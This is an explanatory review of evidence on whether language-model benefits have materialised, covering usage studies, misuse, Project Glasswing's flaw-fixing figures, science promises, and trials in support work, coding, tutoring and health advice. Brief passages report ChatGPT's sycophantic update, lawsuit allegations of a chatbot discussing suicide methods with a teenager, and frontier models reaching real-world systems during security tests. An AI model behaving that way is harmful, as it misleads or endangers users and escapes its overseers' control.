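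The categories also group trivial requests with ones where a wrong answer could kill someone, such as questions about chest pain. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later paper with the same title as the OpenAI study, uses conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It applies OpenAI's categories so that the results can be compared, and notes that "seeking information" covers celebrity trivia, legal questions and the interpretation of symptoms. Checking whether the answers do good requires categories about as fine as those in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which divides health requests alone into twelve kinds, from symptom questions to medical paperwork. That paper also compares its classifier with human labels on a sample of 100 conversations.

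Donated conversations give outsiders a way to check the companies' picture, though people probably keep their most embarrassing ones to themselves.

### Why a log shows use but not benefit

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The company describes its findings as showing "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity", but heavier use doesn't show that people benefit. Someone may send more messages because the answers are useful, or because earlier answers were wrong and they had to ask again.

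Usage records don't show how much of the educational use of language models is beneficial. Requests for tutoring or teaching made up 10.2% of ChatGPT messages. In the coursework conversations that Anthropic classified, Claude produced documents and reports (21%) about as often as explanations (20%). Some students presumably hand in such documents as their own work, and the GPT-3 researchers had listed fraudulent essays as a misuse. The same request can therefore count as a promised benefit or a feared harm, depending on what the student does after the logged conversation.

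Chatterji and colleagues came closer to measuring benefit by checking whether a user's next message expressed satisfaction. By July 2025, good exchanges were more than four times as common as bad ones. The ratio was highest, at over seven, for self-expression, which includes personal relationships. But people can enjoy a conversation that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users.

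Users also report large gains in company surveys. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 people, 86% reported working faster and 69% reported better work. The sample favored satisfied users, because people disappointed by Claude would mostly have stopped using it and Anthropic excluded infrequent users. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

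Chatterji and colleagues cite a stronger kind of evidence, an estimate by the economists Collis and Brynjolfsson that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to American consumers in 2024. The estimate is based on experiments that measured how much people would pay for the tool. It shows that people value chatbots highly, but people can also value bad advice if they don't know it is bad.

### Uses that the documents missed

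OpenAI's researchers predicted that programmers would use language models for auto-completion, in which the software finishes a line or function the programmer has begun. Programmers now also use agents, which take a goal, edit many files, run tests and correct their own mistakes. Anthropic reports that its models can work this way for hours.

This kind of delegation has spread beyond code. When people write a blog post in an ordinary chat with Claude, the median conversation has 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt. Researchers in 2019 and 2020 correctly predicted these uses but expected people to delegate much less.

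They missed personal advice and companionship more completely. The GPT-2 announcement refers to "more capable dialogue agents", which covers chatbots that people confide in, but it does not mention this use. This had already happened in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it.

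Estimates of how common this use is depend on which people and apps are counted. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* reports that OpenAI's researchers called this share "fairly small". At June 2025 volume, 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day. The ChatGPT study excludes people who gave their age as under 18 and does not cover separate companion apps. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's media use, found that 72% of US teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once.

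The researchers therefore deserve credit for predicting how language models would be used for writing, translation and code, but not how much. They deserve less credit for predicting dialogue systems, because they did not predict what people would want to talk about, and almost any later chatbot would have made the prediction true.

### The fears of 2019

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or fakes, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords). It therefore chose a staged release, publishing smaller versions of the model first and watching how people used them. It released a version about 8% of the full size in February 2019, one about a quarter of the size in May, and one about half the size in August. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) that malicious use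 of the August version could change its plan to release the full model.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November and said that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI believed the staged release and its partnerships with outside researchers had helped it anticipate malicious uses. One partner, the Middlebury Institute, had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

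The staged release probably doesn't explain why so little misuse occurred. Two graduate students built and published their own copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, before OpenAI released the full model. Six months after the full release, OpenAI's researchers reported in the GPT-3 paper that they had found no successful misuse by the low- and mid-skill groups whose forums they monitored. Professional analysts told them that nobody had convincingly shown language models to be much better than existing ways of producing text. GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth a criminal's time. The researchers could have missed some misuse, because skilled state groups do not discuss their work in open forums.

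They also expected malicious groups to become more interested in language models once the models were consistent and easy to steer, because a propaganda bot that writes nonsense 1% of the time still needs a person to check its posts.

In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts belonging to five covert propaganda campaigns that had used its models to write posts and comments. It linked the campaigns to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, and judged that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by using the models. By May 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 sites publishing AI-written news with little human oversight.

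The security company Barracuda and academic researchers estimated that AI generated 51% of the spam they examined from April 2025. The estimate is uncertain because detectors of AI text make mistakes. It also does not mean that the amount of spam doubled, since many spammers may have used AI to write messages they would otherwise have written themselves. Any added harm would come from spam that is cheaper to send or more convincing.

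Impersonation has done clearer damage. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to invent professional identities, pass technical interviews and keep remote jobs at American companies, earning money for their government in breach of sanctions. With Claude, they no longer needed the years of training this had previously required.

All four kinds of misuse that OpenAI feared have therefore occurred, but mostly several years after GPT-2, when people had much better models. The benefits arrived at about the same time, also because the models had improved. Both companies and fraudsters can use a model that drafts letters without supervision. The size of the harm remains poorly measured, since fraud statistics rarely record what software the criminal used.

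### Harms from ordinary use

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper analysed misuse by asking who might attack others and with what resources. It also looked at some unintended harms, and found that GPT-3 associated 83% of 388 occupations more strongly with men than with women. It did not discuss whether a long, ordinary conversation might harm the user.

Several lawsuits now centre on that possibility. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that the company's safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September. It later denied in court that it had caused his death, and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four from families over suicides and three from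 adults who allege that the chatbot drew them into delusions. The Nightly reported in 2025 that the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions.

These are allegations, and even a proven case would not show how often such harm occurs. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or more than a million people a week at the time. Many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and some may have found help through it. The estimate shows how many people a chatbot's responses could affect, but not whether those responses made them safer.

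The published usage studies can't settle this either. Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who gave their age as under 18, banned accounts, and deleted conversations. These exclusions are sensible for protecting privacy, but they remove many of the teenagers who may be most at risk and many of the fraudsters OpenAI has caught.

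## Promises for the strongest current models: software defence and scientific discovery

OpenAI had released GPT-2 long before anyone could check the promises made for it. Companies are still deciding who may use the strongest models of 2026, so the benefits they claim can affect those decisions. Many of the boldest claims are about safer software and faster science.

### What Anthropic promised for software defence

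On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It invited about 150 more organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

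Anthropic's main promise was a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders, but it set no figure or deadline for this. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed. It published its first results in May.

Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have equally capable models, and that some might be less careful. The benefit is partly protection against a danger that the research itself increases, as with Face2Face and public awareness of forged videos. The size of that increase depends on whether Anthropic's work sped up its rivals, which nobody can observe.

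### From a flaw found to a flaw fixed

Finding a software flaw protects users only after someone confirms it and reports it to the program's maintainers, the maintainers write a fix, and users install it. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts most of these steps for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain. These are the figures for 2 November 2026.

| Step | Number of flaws |
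|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired, with the fix released | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | Not counted |
| Attack prevented | Not counted |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the firms' review, so some of those may be false alarms. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that a shortage of people to check the findings is holding the company back.

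The best-known criticism comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he called the number of fixes "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that 217 flaws had been marked as fixed and another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers.

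The 217 fixes are 0.6% of the candidates, which is too harsh a measure because nobody has reviewed most of the candidates. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, the 217 covers only entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. The choice of count also changes the trend. Garrity found only 15 new fixes between early September and early November, but Anthropic's wider count rose by 208 from the 421 given in his previous review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

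Even on the wider count, maintainers had repaired only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), listed 75 repairs out of 530 serious flaws, or 14%, and gave three reasons for the low rate. Most of the reports were recent, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. The first reason still partly applies, since more than half of the reports in the ledger were added after Garrity's September review. The overload is a more lasting problem, and some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

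The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers will probably never fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 covered in VulnCheck's review, he decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones and had not yet decided on nine. One project's results cannot refute a rate based on thousands of findings, especially if the firms did not review its reports. Disagreement over severity is more general. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

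Garrity mistakenly took the roughly 1,650 ledger entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the label means that Claude found the same flaw twice. The duplicates therefore suggest that the 37,966 candidates contain many repeats. Garrity's worry about delay still has some support, because maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them.

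None of these figures covers what partners fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. A company that owns its code can repair it without waiting for a volunteer, so most of Glasswing's benefit may well be out of public view. That makes the benefit uncertain, and it would be wrong to assume that the hidden part is large.

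AI could also help repair flaws, but so far it is better at finding them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models from the first half of 2026 to repair six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without also changing how the program behaved. Six difficult flaws are a small test, and newer models may do better. KIberblick's own project suggests that checking findings carefully before reporting them helps more. Its staff check every AI finding, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws the staff reported, though the site has an obvious interest in this comparison.

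### From fixes to attacks prevented

Repairs have also surged in commercial software. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October update fixed more flaws than the company fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. Microsoft credited language models for the volume. The company is a Glasswing partner, but Krebs does not say how many of the flaws Mythos found, so the full total can't be counted as a benefit of Glasswing.

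Very few flaws are ever used in an attack. In a year when Microsoft fixed more than 4,000 flaws, the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited had gained only 26 in Microsoft products by October. If that ratio is typical, fixing a thousand flaws might prevent attacks on six or seven of them, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The share of flaws that are exploited could rise as AI makes attacks cheaper.

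VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and Garrity suggests that the rest may be of little use to attackers. But flaws also go unexploited when maintainers repair them in time, so a successful defence would produce the same low number.

Repairs also have to reach users. Companies often test updates before installing them, and Krebs reports that the huge updates are straining the teams who do this. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record. Publishing a fix may even leave organisations worse off until they install it, because it reveals the flaw to attackers.

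Meanwhile, attacks have increased. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same on 3 November. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

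This does not prove that Glasswing failed, since there might have been more attacks without it. The NCSC said that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. It also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Finding thousands of unknown flaws does little for an organisation that neglects basic precautions. Restricting Mythos could not have stopped these attackers, because they had other models.

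Mythos helped staff at a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. This is Anthropic's clearest example of a prevented crime, and it had little to do with repairing software.

Measuring Glasswing's net benefit would require comparing the damage from attacks with the damage that would have occurred without the project, then subtracting the maintainers' lost time and any harm from the models themselves. Even defensive research has risks: over the summer, models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests. One feasible study would scan a random half of a group of similar software projects first, then compare security incidents in the two halves. So far, Glasswing has shown that AI can find serious flaws and get some of them repaired. It ranks on the outcome ladder as a product in use, but nobody has measured its effect on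 attacks.

### Dated promises about science

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the most detailed recent promises about science. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. The results would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan. He counts the five to ten years from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026. If it arrived this year, the medical advances he predicted would be due between 2031 and 2036.

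Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help cure all disease, perhaps within about a decade. He had set a nearer target in January 2025, when he said he hoped that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he founded, would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later he had moved the target to the end of 2026. A year's delay is ordinary in drug development, but this one came before any patient had taken the drugs, and the slowest stages come after trials begin.

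### Mathematics

Amodei's description of powerful AI included proving unsolved mathematical theorems, and this part has come true. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis posted by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

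A mathematical proof is unusual among benefits because it is complete as soon as someone has checked it. If the aim was to learn whether a statement is true, a checked proof achieves it without customers or volunteers. Mathematicians can write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then confirms that every step follows from the ones before.

Much of this progress also seems unlikely to have happened so soon without AI. Even at the old record pace of four a year, mathematicians working without this help would have needed eight years to resolve 32 such problems. Any single company made less of a difference, since several laboratories have models that can do this work and a rival might have found the same proof within months.

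Most people will notice no difference, however. Djbinder's ranking reflects what interests mathematicians, and many of these theorems have no known practical use. The theorems fulfil promises of new mathematics, but companies that promised better medicine or engineering through mathematics still have to show that it leads to those benefits.

### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasts are nearly as easy to check, because they can be compared with the actual weather within days. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts about as accurate, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found in September 2026 that the model had predicted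 storms' paths that season more accurately than the centre's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.

The centre adopted the forecast quickly because it already had forecasters who compare models every season and a way to warn the public. An extra day of reliable warning could save lives, but accuracy scores don't show how many people left earlier or avoided an unnecessary evacuation. The forecast is in use and measurably better, but its effect on deaths and damage is still an estimate.

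DeepMind's forecasting model is a specialised program that few people could misuse, so its success is a weak argument for releasing a general-purpose model that can also find security flaws. Many of the climate claims Joshi collected have the same weakness.

### Medicine

Trials of a new drug usually have three phases, and most drugs that enter them fail. The first phase mainly tests safety, the second looks for signs of an effect in a fairly small group, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group.

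Rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is among the clearest examples of a drug designed with AI. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to attack and to design the molecule. It reached a candidate drug in about 18 months, less time than the trials have taken so far. In its early phase 2 trial, published in 2025, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20. This is encouraging, but the groups were far too small to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

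Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill now owned by the drug company Takeda, has gone further. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the pill had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations and used machine learning to help choose among molecules, so people disagree about whether to call it an AI drug. It also adds only modestly to what patients would otherwise have had, because in 2022 American regulators approved another pill that acts on the same protein. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any new drug widely accepted as designed by AI.

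AI has also helped patients by suggesting a new use for an old drug. In February 2020, researchers at the company BenevolentAI used its software to propose baricitinib, an arthritis treatment, for COVID-19. American regulators authorised it for emergency use that November and fully approved it for some hospital patients in 2022. In a British trial of more than 8,000 patients, 12% of those given baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who received only usual care. However, doctors were already testing similar drugs and might have found this use for baricitinib without the software.

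Baricitinib moved quickly because doctors already knew its side effects, and hospitals were full of patients whose outcome would be clear within weeks. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a very effective drug can be tested on fewer patients. Better drugs probably would shorten many trials. But however quickly drugs are designed, a trial of an Alzheimer's prevention drug would still have to last long enough to see who falls ill, and a treatment meant to double the lifespan would take decades to confirm directly.

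### Which benefits needed a public release

A company makes at least two decisions about a risky model, whether to build it and whom to let use it, and some benefits support only the decision to build it.

| Benefit | Who needed access to the AI | What remained to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of an open problem | A laboratory's own researchers could be enough | Checking the proof |
| Better hurricane forecast | The developer and the forecasters who use its output | Warning people in time |
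| Repair of a partner's own product | Selected companies | Testing and installing the fix |
| Repair of open-source software | Anthropic's staff, with maintainers receiving reports | Confirming, writing and installing the fix |
| New drug | The drug company | Years of trials and approval |

Mathematics is the clearest case. In December 2026 an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about whether certain transformations of an infinite-dimensional space always map some smaller space within it into itself. Outsiders could not use the model, but anyone can read the proof, so a company can fairly cite such results as a reason to build a model but not as a good reason to release it.

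Software defence is a better argument for wider access, because no company can choose in advance every organisation that needs help. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times the number of open-source repairs on the November dashboard, mostly because the customers were fixing their own code. Some of the benefit therefore did not require Mythos.

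Anthropic has since widened access in stages. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In October it created three levels of access for security professionals, who must qualify to use the models with fewer restrictions. If this screening works, small firms can get help from the professionals they hire, and the case for giving everyone the unrestricted model is much weaker.

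## Trials and causal studies of whether use brings benefit

Glasswing still lacks a comparison group, but researchers have compared people with and without AI in more ordinary uses, including customer support, programming, tutoring and health advice. These comparisons confirmed some of the promised benefits, but others were small or missing, even where many people use the tools.

### How a comparison works

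A usage record covers people who chose a tool, or whose employer chose it for them, and cannot show how they would have done without it. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the tool and who doesn't. With enough participants, the two groups have about the same average skill and motivation, so a clear difference in their results probably comes from the tool.

Sometimes researchers can't randomly assign a tool, for example because a company has already decided who gets it. They can then try a quasi-experiment, which uses differences in access that arose without random assignment. The most common kind, difference-in-differences, compares the change in outcomes among people who got the tool with the change over the same period among people who didn't. This removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups, but it assumes that both would have changed by the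 same amount without the tool.

### Customer support

The measured benefit can depend heavily on the choice of comparison. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. From autumn 2020 their employer gradually gave some of them an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3. It suggested replies, which the agents could send, edit or ignore.

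Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that the assistant increased the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15%, after adjusting for the month, each agent's usual performance and their time in the job. Simply comparing users with non-users would have given a gain of 47%, about three times as large, since agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour and agents who never received it resolved 1.7. But the agents who received it had already been resolving 2.0 an hour beforehand, so their own improvement was 25%, and they were also gaining experience during that time.

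Managers chose who received the assistant and when, so some bias may remain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this using the date the assistant first reached each agent's team, and found an even larger gain. Agents worked faster, and customers were about as satisfied as before.

The least skilled agents gained the most, about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with six months' experience who did not. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

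*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects in a randomised trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online shopping company. In early 2024 Alibaba gave an assistant based on its Qwen models to about half of 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes, and raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Customers were just as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days.

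Agents used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, so the average across all chats understates the effect of using them. Ni and colleagues estimate that actual use shortened chats by about 4%, still less than the 8.5% reduction that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found from access alone. The American firm's chats lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. Alibaba's agents handled routine refunds and returns and already had a library of standard replies, so there was less for an assistant to improve.

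The assistant lowered ratings and increased repeat contacts for the best fifth of Alibaba's agents. Alibaba gave it to every agent the day after the trial ended. Someone who looked only at adoption would have seen a complete success and missed the decline among the best agents.

### Programming

Programmers have been poor judges of how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

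The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to other settings or later models. These programmers knew their projects unusually well, and more than half had never used Cursor.

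METR (2026) did not find the slowdown again in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these estimates.

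Its main reason is that programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. The experiment therefore missed many tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

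An outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports METR's explanation. It estimated a 6% gain overall, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. If the programmers held back more of those tasks, the 6% figure is too low.

In a survey METR (2026) published in May 2026, programmers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. But the first trial was under way in March 2025, and its participants were wrong about whether AI was helping them at all. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that trial. Respondents estimated value, while the trial measured speed, so the two results can't contradict each other directly. Even so, the trial is a good reason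 to distrust the reported doubling, and also the 86% of respondents to Anthropic's survey who said they worked faster.

Timing one person's work can also miss extra work for colleagues. METR's first trial, for example, counted the time developers spent responding to code reviews, but not the reviewers' time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites records from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster. The Faros records have no randomised comparison, so something other than AI may explain part of these increases.

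The same review reports that, according to Google's chief executive, AI now generates 75% of the company's new code. That is very wide use, but the figure does not measure how much additional useful software Google produces.

### Earnings and hours in Denmark

If chatbots make workers more productive, the gain might eventually appear in their pay or working hours. Researchers can check this in Denmark, where the statistics agency can link surveys to official records of both. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including teachers, accountants and software developers. The study compared how earnings and hours changed for chatbot users and similar non-users, from before ChatGPT's release until two years after it.

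They found no effect on average earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. This was also true of daily chatbot users and of people who reported large time savings. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

Chatbots may still have been useful despite this finding. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported average time savings of only 3%. If employers had passed half of that on in wages, earnings would have risen by 1.5%, too small an increase for the later version to rule out. Most users also said they spent the saved time on other tasks, so their recorded hours would not have fallen. Employers or their customers may have received the benefit instead.

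Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Too few users switched to change average earnings, and people who change jobs may be more ambitious to begin with.

Humlum and Vestergaard also tested the fear that employers were using chatbots to replace young staff. Early-career employment had fallen in the exposed occupations, as it had in the United States, but it had not fallen faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Up to the end of 2024, the Danish records support neither that fear nor the promise of higher pay. They do not cover the agents that programmers and office workers use now.

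### Tutoring

A pupil can get more answers right with a chatbot and still learn less. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. All the pupils practised mathematics problems and then took an exam without help. During practice, some had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and some had a version of GPT-4 with safeguards. The safeguards were teacher-supplied hints for each problem and instructions not to give the answer away.

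In the practice sessions, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils with only their books, and pupils with the safeguarded chatbot scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only their books, while pupils who had used the safeguarded version did about as well as the books-only group.

The safeguards therefore prevented most of the harm, but they did not produce a measurable gain in learning. A company that tested its tutor only during practice would have reported a very large benefit, and its usage figures would probably have looked good too. A better model may not solve the problem, because pupils can copy correct answers too.

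By contrast, the support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues apparently learned from the assistant's suggestions. When technical faults cut it off, they still worked faster than they had before they first received it, and those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept more of the gain. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent sees how a customer responds to each reply, while a pupil who copies an answer may never think about the method. Whether AI helps people learn seems to depend on what they have to do with its output.

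### Health advice

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had asked chatbots about their health in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested almost exactly this decision. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

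| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the comparison group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's opening message was incomplete. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion, understandably, since only about a third of the models' suggestions were correct. When two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care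 and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill. Someone in pain would know their own symptoms better and might ask more questions, but might also be too frightened to describe them clearly. The trial is still the best evidence here on whether chatbots help the public decide when to seek care, and it found that the three chatbots tested did not help.

Newer models do better in some tests without human users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on judging how urgently patients should seek care. Five models together scored 63.6% when they had to answer in a fixed format and 70.1% when they could answer naturally. GPT-5.3 Instant, which the researchers added later, scored 81.5% in the natural format. These tests did not measure whether people using the newer models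 would describe their symptoms fully and follow the advice. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients in place of their participants, but the results did not reliably predict how real people would do.

Medical training seems to make chatbots more useful. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those using a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew which details mattered and could recognise a sensible suggestion. The trial tested diagnosis with the tool at hand, so it does not show that the students learned any rheumatology.

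Hospitals have begun trials with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial that randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot on their own before seeing a specialist, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist directly. The main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication. These matter in a crowded hospital, but they don't measure whether patients recovered.

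### Facial recognition and crime

Police forces could randomise facial recognition fairly easily, for example by drawing lots each week to decide which of several similar districts gets the cameras. But they have rarely introduced surveillance technology systematically, which Slobogin and Brayne give as a key reason so little is known about its effects. Researchers have therefore had to compare cities that adopted it at different times.

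The largest such study, Deutscher Präventionstag's *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), covers 268 US cities from 1997 to 2020. It uses difference-in-differences to compare violent crime in cities that adopted facial recognition at different times. It concludes that the technology helped to reduce rates of felony violence and homicide without increasing racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. This is the strongest evidence so far that police facial recognition has benefits beyond the arrests themselves.

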